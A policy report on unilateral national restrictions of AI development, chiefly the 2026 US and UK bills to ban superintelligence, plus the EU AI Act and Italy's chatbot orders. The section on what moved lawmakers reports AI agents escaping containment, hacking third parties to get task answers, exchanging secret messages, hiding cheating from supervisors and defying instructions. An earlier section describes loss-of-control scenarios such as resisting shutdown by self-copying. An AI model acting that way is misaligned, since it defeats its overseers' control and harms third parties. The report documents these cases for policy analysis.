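# Why and when individual states restrict AI development on their own

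## What is a unilateral restriction on AI development?

A unilateral restriction on AI development is a limit that one state puts on artificial intelligence within its own jurisdiction, without a matching commitment from any other state. These restrictions range in severity from a duty to report who is buying computer chips to a prison sentence for building a forbidden system. In 2026, lawmakers in the United States and the United Kingdom proposed some of the strictest yet, including bans on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks.

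As of early December 2026, no country has enacted such a ban or a general pause on AI development. On 1 December, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, called AI a "national emergency" on the Senate floor and asked Congress for both measures (Giella 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*). Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, expects the next attempt in January, when Sanders's side will hold the Senate majority. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Bill on 8 September, but the government does not support it (Stan 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

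In this report, "state" means a sovereign country. US states such as California have no foreign policy and cannot close their borders to one another, but they set different rules within a single market, so they provide evidence about the effects of uneven rules.

### Acting alone, acting on a condition, acting together

A conditional restriction is a limit that a state will adopt or keep only if named rivals do the same. A mutual restriction binds two or more states by agreement, usually with some way for each to check on the others. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a mutual restriction in detail. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes a regime based on a proposal of this kind, in which states would prohibit the largest training runs, gather AI chips into monitored data centres, restrict research that would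 undermine the limit, and let rivals verify all of it.

The heads of two leading AI companies have publicly taken the conditional position. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies were pausing too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would be "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries also slowed. Both remarks appear in the findings of the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders introduced in March. Sanders uses them to support a moratorium that the United States would begin by itself, but they are weak support for it because neither man offered to stop first.

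A restriction can be conditional and still be unilateral. The same bill would halt the construction of AI data centres until Congress passes laws on product safety, jobs, electricity bills and several other matters. A halt that lasts for a set time or until a stated condition is met is called a moratorium, or pause. This moratorium is unilateral because its condition concerns what Congress does, and Chinese construction of data centres would neither start nor end it.

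A government may be willing to pause AI development if its rivals do too, but unwilling to pause alone. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models this difference using two states that each choose between racing towards superintelligence and pausing. For each state, it calculates how bad an uncontrolled system would have to be for the state to pause if its rival also pauses, and how bad it would have to be for the state to pause even if its rival keeps racing. When fear of the technology is strong enough for a joint pause but too weak for a lone one, each state will do whatever it expects the other to do.

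Actual proposals mix the types. To spread its limits to other countries, Sanders's data-centre bill would bar exports of computing hardware for AI data centres, or for large-scale training and deployment, to any country without comparable laws. Sobel's supporters also want the prime minister to use Britain's G20 presidency to seek an international agreement. These lawmakers see a national ban as a first step that will not be enough on its own.

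### What a state can restrict

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a rule written for "frontier" models covers different systems from one year to the next. Developers produce these models through training, a long computation that adjusts a model's internal numbers, called weights, to fit enormous amounts of data. Training requires compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI models. According to Barnett, training a frontier model takes 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, while running the finished model takes a single cluster of a few chips.

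Because of this gap, people who fear the most dangerous systems want to restrict development, and regard limits on release or use as too late. A finished model is a set of files. The weights of the largest openly available models come to about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive, and Barnett argues that a state could hardly prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy. Training at the present scale is easier to detect. *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that governments can stop cutting-edge AI without intruding much on ordinary people's civil liberties, as long as it needs so many specialised chips and so much power. It cautions that in ten years a consumer laptop might be enough, if chips and algorithms keep improving.

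Restrictions on release or use govern which models a company may offer the public, for which purposes, and after what checks, without limiting what it develops internally. They may be all a state needs to address harms that arise only when people use a system, such as a breach of privacy by a chatbot.

A government can restrict AI development by limiting chips, the size of training runs, or the research that makes training more efficient. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues for covering both computing power and algorithms, because progress in either one can make up for a limit on the other. The size of that effect is uncertain. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. Even at the low end, a cap left unchanged for two years would allow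 models that would have needed nine times the permitted compute when the cap was set.

Arranged roughly from light to heavy, the options look like this:

- Disclosure duties make companies report what they have or what they are doing. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a campaign group's draft of a British law, would make designated suppliers of compute keep a register of their customers and show it to the government on request.
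- Licensing makes a company wait for official approval. Sanders's data-centre bill would keep its moratorium in force until federal law requires the government to approve AI products before their release.
- Compute limits cap the machinery. The same bill would stop all building and upgrading of AI data centres, including sites above 20 megawatts with the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI work.
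- A pause stops the work itself for a time. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, propose to halt advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules and model reviews in place.
- A permanent ban has no end date. The same proposal would forbid any person or entity to develop or deploy superintelligence.

All five examples are proposals, though some governments already have lighter rules in force. The order is also debatable, because a permanent ban on superintelligence, which nobody has built, could cost a company less this year than a stop on new data centres would. The cost of the ban depends on how the law defines superintelligence, and the drafters disagree about that.

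### Superintelligence and loss of control

Roussel and colleagues use the definition they consider least controversial: a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all economically relevant domains. Sanders and Casar's American bill has a lower threshold. It covers any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Most writers call a system that matches human performance artificial general intelligence, or AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines AGI as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, and reserves "superintelligence" for something perhaps as far ahead of us as we are of frogs. By those definitions, the bill would ban a good deal of AGI too. It also covers any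 AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

ControlAI's British text defines superintelligence by the danger a system poses rather than by its general ability. It covers an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise, circumvent or subvert the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, a separate proposal, refers to systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". A system that equalled people at most office work but threatened nobody would therefore count as superintelligence under the US definition but not under the British one.

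The British draft would make it an offence to work intentionally towards AI that carries out AI research largely by itself, whether or not a superintelligence resulted. That clause would come much closer to present-day practice, since Rendall and colleagues observe that AI coding agents already have a crucial role in AI engineering.

All of these definitions reflect a fear of loss of control, in which people can no longer correct, limit or shut down an AI system that acts against their interests. Developers train AI by rewarding behaviour, but many different goals can produce the same behaviour during training, so a system may pursue a goal its developers never intended once it is deployed. This can happen even if the system is neither malicious nor conscious. A system can achieve almost any goal more easily if it keeps running and has more resources. Rendall and colleagues therefore expect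 a badly aligned superintelligence to resist being switched off, for instance by copying itself across the internet, and they doubt that people could stop it then.

The likelihood of any of this is still disputed. Rendall and colleagues themselves quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that such power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. But a government can identify the kind of harm without settling its probability, and whether acting alone can work depends heavily on the kind of harm.

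### Harms that stay at home and harms that cross borders

When a large data centre strains a local grid, the people who face higher bills or power cuts mostly live nearby. Sanders's data-centre bill addresses several such harms: higher electricity costs for consumers, damage to the local environment, and communities' lack of say in what companies build next to them. These concerns have considerable political force. Giella cites a Gallup finding that 70 per cent of Americans oppose AI data centres in their area, and reports that voters passed 46 of 47 measures restricting them in the November 2026 midterms.

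A state can protect itself on its own against this kind of harm. If it refuses the data centre, its grid keeps the spare capacity, even if a distant country accepts one. The refusing state may lose investment, but it still gets the protection it wanted.

Loss of control, by contrast, threatens both the developer and its rival, so Roussel and colleagues call it a "public cost". Sobel argued in PoliticsHome, ahead of his bill, that a superintelligence would endanger its home country no less than everyone else. A national ban therefore leaves citizens exposed to AI built in other countries.

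A hypothetical example shows how much risk remains after a unilateral restriction. Suppose two countries each run a superintelligence programme, and each programme carries an independent 15 per cent chance of catastrophe. (Roussel and colleagues assume 15 per cent for a state that races; nobody has measured it.) With both programmes running, everyone faces a risk of about 28 per cent. If one country stops, its citizens still face 15 per cent. If both continue and a third country with no programme of its own bans superintelligence, its citizens still face about 28 per cent, however strict the ban.

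In this example, then, a lone ban by a country with an AI programme removes roughly half the danger but cannot ensure safety. This calculation leaves out the other side's reaction. A rival might hurry to exploit the gap, or might slow down because it no longer has a competitor. Restricted work might also move to a permissive country, an effect known as leakage.

Rendall and colleagues call the underlying problem the "unilateralist's curse", meaning that when many actors can each take a dangerous step, the least cautious one determines the outcome. They are more hopeful about unilateral safety research, which they think can protect both foreigners and citizens even where a unilateral ban cannot. If one state worked out how to keep advanced AI under control and shared the method, others would probably adopt it, since no state gains when a rival loses control of a superintelligence.

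Many harms fall between the two types. A data centre that strains a town's grid also emits greenhouse gases that warm every country. Job losses happen at home, but a ban on developing AI would not prevent them if local firms could still buy AI services from abroad. To prevent them, a state would have to restrict the use of AI, though a rule on domestic use does not constrain foreign laboratories. A state can therefore easily choose a restriction that misses the harm it wants to prevent.

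### Where the frontier developers are

A state can directly stop only what happens on its own territory, so how much risk a ban on frontier development removes depends on which developers operate there. Rendall and colleagues place the United States and China at the forefront. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are American companies. In China, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. Roussel and colleagues note that critics of a lone American halt often cite this plan. Britain is a partial exception among the other countries because Google DeepMind, which has an American parent company, has its head office in London.

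More countries have ambitions in advanced AI than have the capability to develop it at the frontier. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that counted 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries. Few of those countries could affect frontier development much by banning AI development at home.

In a contest between two states, the leader is the state whose developers are ahead, currently the United States, and the follower is its rival, currently China. Catch-up time is the number of months the leader could halt development before the follower caught up. Barnett warns that a state that slows its own development risks falling behind its rivals, and concludes that almost any lasting restraint needs international verification. A leader with a long catch-up time could still pause and stay ahead, even if the same pause would make a narrow leader lose its position.

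A government with no frontier laboratory in its territory may still have influence over AI development by controlling something that every frontier laboratory has to buy. A small number of factories make virtually all high-end AI chips, and those factories depend on a handful of suppliers for memory and for the lithography machines that print the circuits. A large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan.

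## Why do some lawmakers want their own country to ban superintelligence?

In September 2026, lawmakers in Washington and London announced bills within five days of each other to ban superintelligence. Supporters in both countries argue first that nobody can reliably control such a system, so a country that lets a company build one endangers itself, whatever its rivals do. They also cite concerns about jobs, corporate power and national security, though some of these arguments support a ban much better than others.

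### The Sanders–Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September with Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

The bill defines superintelligence in two ways, by ability and by danger. The ability test changed during September. The summary by Sanders and Casar covered systems that merely match human performance, but the text they released on 23 September appears narrower. *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (Stan, 2026) describes this text as covering a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks. The danger test covers any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or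 disempowerment of humanity.

Alongside the ban, the bill would pause work on "advanced" AI, which Stan reports as systems trained with 10^25 or more operations (single arithmetic steps). Ten thousand chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second during training, would reach that threshold in about 29 days. The pause would therefore stop large AI companies' work on such systems but would not affect most universities and small firms.

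The pause would start at once and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. That condition would give the president a good deal of influence over how long the pause lasts. A president could prolong it by leaving posts empty, or shorten it by filling them quickly and accepting weak rules.

After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Sanders and Casar also want the department to monitor frontier systems throughout their lifecycle and to supervise both the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, and the destruction of any superintelligence.

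Anyone who violated or tried to evade the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders says companies would face the "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means forced dissolution. The office compares the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, which suggests that the sponsors see the technology as more like a weapon than an unsafe product.

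The bill would also direct the United States to seek a worldwide ban through international agreements, cooperation with allies, and export controls. The domestic ban would apply even if no other country agreed to one. Casar acknowledged that some critics, including people in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory pause at home without an international agreement. According to Roll Call, he said that no other industry runs on voluntary commitments based on companies' own risk tolerance. That is a fair argument against self-regulation, but it doesn't address the critics' worry that foreign developers would carry on.

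### Would the ban catch present models?

Under the summary's wording, a current frontier model may well count as superintelligence already. A system would qualify if it matched "human cognitive performance" across "a broad range" of tasks, but the summary doesn't specify which humans or how broad a range. A current model would probably qualify if compared with an average adult doing written work, but probably not if compared with the best specialist in each field. The summary also covers any system that someone could "easily" modify to reach the threshold, so a developer could not avoid the definition simply by holding back a few tools or a last round of training.

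OpenAI released its Astra model on the day Sanders announced the bill. Axios reports that Greg Brockman, the company's president, said Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, or human-level AI. Brockman had a product to promote, so his remark is weak evidence of what Astra can do, but prosecutors could still use it against OpenAI in a case under the "match or exceed" wording.

The definition matters a great deal because the ban covers deployment as well as development. If Astra counted as superintelligence, OpenAI would have to withdraw a model that customers were using, and the new department would supervise its destruction. If Astra counted only as advanced AI, the pause would instead stop work on its successors. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs, so the sponsors probably did not mean to outlaw products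 already on sale. The later wording, which requires a system to beat humans in most domains, fits that intention better, but someone would still have to choose the domains and the people to compare the system with.

An earlier Senate bill defines superintelligence more tightly. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* describes the bill's definition as AI that can work autonomously for long periods in open-ended environments, match or exceed humans across most domains, and potentially modify itself to get around human control. A system that merely equals people at office work would not meet the last condition. Precision matters less in this bill, though, because it would set up a testing programme. If officials wrongly classified a model as superintelligence, the model would undergo an evaluation, but nobody would go to prison for building it.

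The Sanders–Casar bill might also cover present models in another way. According to Roll Call, Casar highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. Stan describes self-modification more mildly, as a warning sign to watch for. If the law banned such systems outright, the capacity to deceive would be the most troublesome item on the list, because AI agents at OpenAI had already tried to hide their cheating from their supervisors that summer. Sanders cited that incident when he announced the bill.

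### The British bill and the lawmakers' letter

Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Bill on 8 September under the Ten Minute Rule, a procedure that lets MPs outside the government argue briefly for their own legislation. The bill would prohibit developing, deploying and operating artificial superintelligence systems. ControlAI's published draft also includes monitoring and control powers, and lists the "effective prevention" of such systems within the United Kingdom as its first purpose.

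Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that ControlAI, not Sobel, drafted the bill. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) explains that bills of this kind have little chance of becoming law without government backing, and that MPs often propose them to raise awareness of an issue. The support such a bill attracts is therefore a better measure of its success than its progress through Parliament.

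By that measure, Sobel's bill did well. On 11 September, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support it. Stan (2026), in *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban*, lists 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service, among them. The Labour left-winger John McDonnell, the former Conservative minister Zac Goldsmith and Arlene Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland, all signed. The signatories asked Burnham to build a "coalition of the willing" against what they called a national and international security threat. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach.

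Sobel has also joined a larger group of over 125 parliamentarians, which he described in PoliticsHome. The group recognises superintelligence as a security threat and supports ControlAI's call for binding regulation of the most powerful AI. Binding regulation is a weaker demand than a ban, so the group's size does not show how many British lawmakers want a ban.

The bill's second reading, which would have been its first full debate, was due on 13 November, but it is unclear whether MPs reached it. On 18 November, Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, announced a debate led by Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP. If that was the first debate on the subject, MPs cannot have debated Sobel's bill five days earlier. But "first" may not be strictly accurate, because Mansfield (2026), in *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*, had reported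 that Lake would speak in a Commons debate on the evening of 26 October.

### Slotkin's pause

Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, joined the calls for a halt in December. In an interview for *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China* (Popli, 2026), she asked for an immediate pause on developing the most advanced models and building new data centres. She also wants to stop sales of powerful chips to China. Her plan also includes an AI Bill of Rights, according to *US Sen. Elissa Slotkin calls for moratorium on advanced AI projects* (McNamara, 2026).

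Slotkin argues that restraining AI is a pressing matter of national security. Opponents of a pause often make the same argument for racing ahead. An American pause gives Chinese developers time to catch up, but they should catch up more slowly if the United States also withholds chips, which helps to explain how Slotkin reaches the opposite conclusion. Her chip restriction targets China, whereas the export ban in Sanders's March data-centre bill applied to any country without comparable laws, and a country could regain access by passing them.

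She also wants a congressional committee on AI safety with members from both parties and both chambers, modeled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which Congress formed in 1946 to oversee civilian and military uses of nuclear technology. The United States kept building reactors and bombs under that committee's supervision, so the precedent supports political control of a dangerous technology more than giving it up, and it fits a proposal to pause better than a permanent ban.

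In *Now is the moment for action*, Slotkin (2026) calls for guardrails "Now. Not in a year or two." She gives three reasons for acting soon: the economy, the future of work and national security.

### Loss of control, jobs, corporate power and security

Sanders's main argument is that it would be irresponsible to let the major AI companies make their technology more powerful because, by his account, their own leaders acknowledge that they do not fully understand it and that it is escaping their control. His office adds that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each promised in earlier years to stop or slow down if their systems advanced faster than their safeguards, and it presents the bill as a way to make them keep those promises.

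Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reports that several current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thinks superintelligence could turn out either very well or very badly and objects to "playing such games". Swante Scholz, who works on software at Google DeepMind and was speaking only for himself, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the present path. These few endorsements don't show how common such views are among their colleagues. Axios also notes an opposing complaint, that talk of apocalypse is a kind of advertising for the industry and distracts from what AI does to people now.

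The risk of losing control is the clearest reason for a country to ban superintelligence on its own. If nobody can control a superintelligence, a country gains nothing by building one first, so a ban makes sense even if a rival keeps going. Its citizens would still be exposed to whatever the rival builds.

Sanders's earlier proposal, a March bill to halt data-centre construction, emphasised jobs more than the September announcement, which does not mention employment. *Section by Section* (2026), a summary of the bill, begins its findings with Elon Musk's prediction that AI and robots will replace all jobs. It then quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who thinks AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years.

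A ban on superintelligence would do little for most of those workers, because a company can replace a junior accountant with software that is nowhere near surpassing humans in most domains. The "match or exceed" wording would have covered more of the systems that employers might use in place of staff, so the sponsors made the ban less relevant to job losses when they dropped "match". The pause could still delay job losses by holding back the next generation of models.

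Sanders also objects to who is making the decisions. He said in September that the public, rather than a few "Big Tech oligarchs", must decide humanity's future. Many people who doubt that AI will ever escape control could accept this argument, but it doesn't specifically support a ban. In June, Sanders had proposed another remedy, a bill to create a sovereign wealth fund financed by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. Such a fund might be enough if concentrated ownership were the only problem, but it wouldn't address the fear of losing control, because a publicly owned superintelligence would be no easier to control than a private one.

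The security case comes in three versions, which lead to different policies:

- Superintelligence may itself attack the state. Sobel makes this argument, and the Sanders–Casar summary makes it too when it mentions the overthrow of the US government. A ban answers it directly.
- People may use AI as a weapon. Sanders's office warns that AI could help someone develop a bioweapon that kills tens of millions. Such a system need not be superintelligent, so this argument gives more support to the bill's rules on precursor characteristics than to the ban.
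- A rival state may gain the advantage. This worry leads Slotkin to restrict chip exports, and leads many others to oppose a pause altogether.

ControlAI also complains that the companies protect American technology badly. In its statement *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour accuse them of publishing key techniques, securing their systems poorly, and losing trained staff to Chinese firms. On this view, companies that race towards superintelligence are already helping America's adversaries. This is a good argument for tighter security rules, but a supporter of the race could accept it without wanting a ban.

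### What moved lawmakers, and when

Calls for a ban predate the events that lawmakers now cite to justify one. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that this could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing it. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent AI researchers, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump.

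Sanders's data-centre bill, which the U.S. Senate (2026) dates to 25 March, quotes the Statement in its findings. He was using it to support a halt to construction, which the Statement does not ask for. In September he proposed a prohibition that went further than the signatories had, because it has no provision for lifting the ban once scientists and the public are satisfied.

In Britain, members of the House of Lords were debating the subject by January 2026. On 8 January, according to the official record, one peer spoke of risks "including extinction" and feared there might be only five years to act (Hansard, 2026). On 29 January, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked the government whether it planned to propose an international moratorium on superintelligent AI, and thanked ControlAI for its support in the same speech (Hansard, 2026). The British campaign therefore had an organisation and sympathetic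 lawmakers before the summer.

In July, the public learned that more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI had escaped containment during a safety exercise. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find answers to the task OpenAI had set them. According to Sanders's office, the agents sent one another tens of thousands of secret messages, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. Axios reports that the agents acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions. Anthropic and Meta also admitted that their models had hacked into other companies' systems.

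Sanders's office described all these cases as "escaping human control", but they differ in some ways. Anthropic said in September that it had told its models they were in a simulation, when a misconfigured test had in fact connected them to the real internet. The company still judged their behaviour misaligned, because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. A model that makes this mistake is dangerous, but the case is weaker evidence of a deliberate escape than the messages between OpenAI's agents.

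There is good evidence that the incidents influenced the American bill. The September announcement describes them at length and says that the bill "addresses these recent events". Sanders's March proposal was about construction, but the September bill, according to its summary, would have a federal agency supervise the removal of specific capabilities from AI systems. One of the summary's two examples is "conducting unauthorized cyberattacks", which the models had just done.

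The incidents also affected lawmakers who were not asking for a ban. Representatives George Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, introduced a bill to monitor how well AI systems can conduct AI research on their own. The announcement from Whitesides's office, *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, cites an AI system that had broken out of its testing environment the month before and compromised a third party. Common Dreams reports that two other members introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would produce voluntary guidelines for deploying AI agents, on the day Sanders and Casar announced their ban. Lawmakers who had seen the same news proposed measures ranging from voluntary guidance to prison sentences. The incidents probably explain why so many of them acted in the same few weeks. Sanders chose the severe end at least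 partly because he had wanted a halt since March.

The incidents' link to the British bill is weaker. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, connects the bills in both countries with growing fears of systems escaping human control. Sobel wrote of "an early warning shot", and Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urged governments not to wait for another one. Campaigners could say this because the summer's incidents changed their minds, or because the incidents gave them a better argument for a ban they already wanted. Given the January debates, the second explanation seems likelier for those at the centre of the campaign, but some of the 70 signatories may well have come to the issue because of the incidents.

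Other events merely happened around the same time. OpenAI released Astra on the day of Sanders's announcement, but nothing suggests that either side timed its move to match the other's. Sanders and Casar unveiled their full text during Chinese president Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. Sanders used the occasion to urge Trump to agree limits on AI with Xi, so he was aware of the visit, but he may not have chosen the date because of it. Slotkin spoke out days after the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia testified before Congress, but the timing is not evidence of her motives.

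Elections are a more serious alternative explanation. *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) reports that progressives see the ban as a top priority for potential Democratic presidential candidates as well as for Congress. "Candidates have got to start talking about it now," Sanders said. Fortune describes several possible 2028 contenders hurrying to publish AI proposals that September. The fear may still be sincere, since a politician can be frightened of a technology and also see votes in restricting it, but the same incidents might have produced fewer bills in a quieter political year.

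### Why ControlAI would ban superintelligence and leave data centres alone

Sanders and Slotkin would both halt data centre construction. ControlAI opposes a halt in the United States alone, but it wants each country to ban superintelligence even if others do not. Leahy and Alfour defend holding both positions by distinguishing superintelligence from its "precursors", meaning the compute, techniques and existing AI systems that a developer would need to build it.

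Armies use precursors in war, scientists use them in biology and mathematics, and programmers use them every day. A country that gives them up alone becomes weaker and has to hope that its rivals will follow, which Leahy and Alfour call "unilateral disarmament". They would therefore limit precursors only through agreements that take effect once a critical mass of countries has joined. They think superintelligence is different because nobody could control it, so a country that renounces it loses nothing it could have used and removes a threat to its own government.

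They also argue that a construction ban would not achieve its aim. Companies could spend the money they saved on better algorithms, run more capable models in their existing data centres, or build new ones in countries such as the United Arab Emirates. Chinese developers would be free to continue. To show how much algorithms can improve, Leahy and Alfour cite researcher Andrej Karpathy's estimate that the original GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model from 2019, may have cost around $43,000 to develop, while training an equivalent now costs about $73. The cost fell nearly 600-fold over seven years, or by a factor of roughly 2.5 a year. This comparison overstates the contribution of algorithms, because chips also became faster and cheaper.

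ControlAI's argument supports the Sanders–Casar bill's ban on superintelligence. But the bill's pause on everything trained with more than 10^25 operations looks like a unilateral limit on a precursor, and so like the disarmament that Leahy and Alfour warn against. Slotkin's plan has the same problem, though her stop on chip sales would at least disadvantage China too.

But if better algorithms let companies reach superintelligence in existing data centres, a government that bans only the final product has to find out what researchers are doing inside those buildings. An inspector can count chips far more easily than judge whether a research project is heading towards a forbidden system. In *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, Krueger (2026), an AI researcher at the University of Montreal and founder of the campaign group Evitable, draws the opposite lesson to ControlAI's. He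 argues that stopping AI is possible but means targeting the chips. ControlAI partly agrees, since it wants an international regime to monitor precursors, and its British draft includes powers to monitor them at home.

The claim that a country loses nothing by banning superintelligence alone also depends on everyone agreeing that superintelligence would be uncontrollable. Donald Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". A government that believes this expects to control a superintelligence once it has one, so it would see giving up superintelligence as disarmament, just as it would see closing the data centres.

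## What motives lie behind the restrictions already in force?

Governments have so far restricted AI mostly to protect personal data and civil rights, police political speech, save electricity and land, and keep secrets from rivals, rather than to prevent loss of control over AI. The main exception is the European Union's AI Act, which requires developers of the largest models to address loss of control among other dangers but lets them continue development.

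The EU belongs here, although it is not a sovereign state, because its AI Act binds all 27 member states without a matching commitment from any outside country.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act became law in 2024 and takes effect in stages. Its Article 5 prohibits a short list of practices, including social scoring, harmful manipulation, and most emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The official reason, according to *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, is that these practices "inherently violate fundamental rights and Union values". The prohibitions cover selling such a system, putting it into service or using it, so a company that only built one in its laboratory would not break them.

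Two more EU bans took effect on 2 December 2026, against AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added them. Its preamble says the bans should not stop companies from developing the technical ability to generate or alter images. A company breaks the rules if it markets a system for a forbidden purpose, or if the system foreseeably produces such material and lacks adequate safeguards. The maker of a general image generator can therefore keep its model and add filters.

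The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, the same threshold as the pause in the Sanders–Casar bill. The bill would stop work on such a model, whereas the Act requires the developer to notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists loss of control as one of five examples of the risks that developers must address, along with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

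The timetable now looks like this, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*:

| Date | What takes effect |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models, including the largest |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of those duties and of the prohibitions; new transparency rules |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI for non-consensual sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material |
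| 2 December 2027 | Rules for "high-risk" uses such as hiring, education and policing |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products such as medical devices |

The Digital Omnibus moved the last two dates back by 16 and 12 months. The official reason is that the technical standards companies need to show compliance were not ready. The law firm Cooley adds that industry and member states had raised serious concerns about the pace. High-risk systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030.

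Commercial aims were part of the EU's AI Act from the start. Its legal basis is the EU's power to harmonise the internal market, and the Omnibus lists a better-functioning market and wider uptake of AI among the Act's purposes, alongside health, safety and fundamental rights. A restriction can also help business, because a company that sells across Europe would rather follow one set of rules than 27.

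### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has twice ordered a chatbot company to stop processing Italians' personal data. Both times it used its power under Article 58(2)(f) of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, to limit or ban such processing.

The Garante issued the first order, against OpenAI, on 30 March 2023. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT for users in Italy and promised to cooperate, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Two weeks later, the Garante's *ChatGPT* (2023) set out the conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data, let people correct or erase false statements about themselves, and ask users their age. It also had to stop citing its contract with users as the legal ground for training on their data, and rely instead on consent or "legitimate interest". At the end of April,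 DW reported that ChatGPT was back in Italy with new privacy information and opt-outs.

On 28 January 2025, days after the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model became popular worldwide, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked how the service handled personal data. The two companies behind it answered that they had not entered the Italian market and that the GDPR did not apply to them. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) rejects both claims and orders them to stop processing the data of people in Italy immediately. It finds, among other problems, that the privacy policy was available only in English, that the companies gave no clear legal ground for each use of data, and that they stored data in China without the safeguards EU law requires.

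Italy's block on DeepSeek was incomplete from the beginning. The app disappeared from the Italian app stores, but people who had already downloaded it could still use it, and the website still worked, according to Longo's *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)*.

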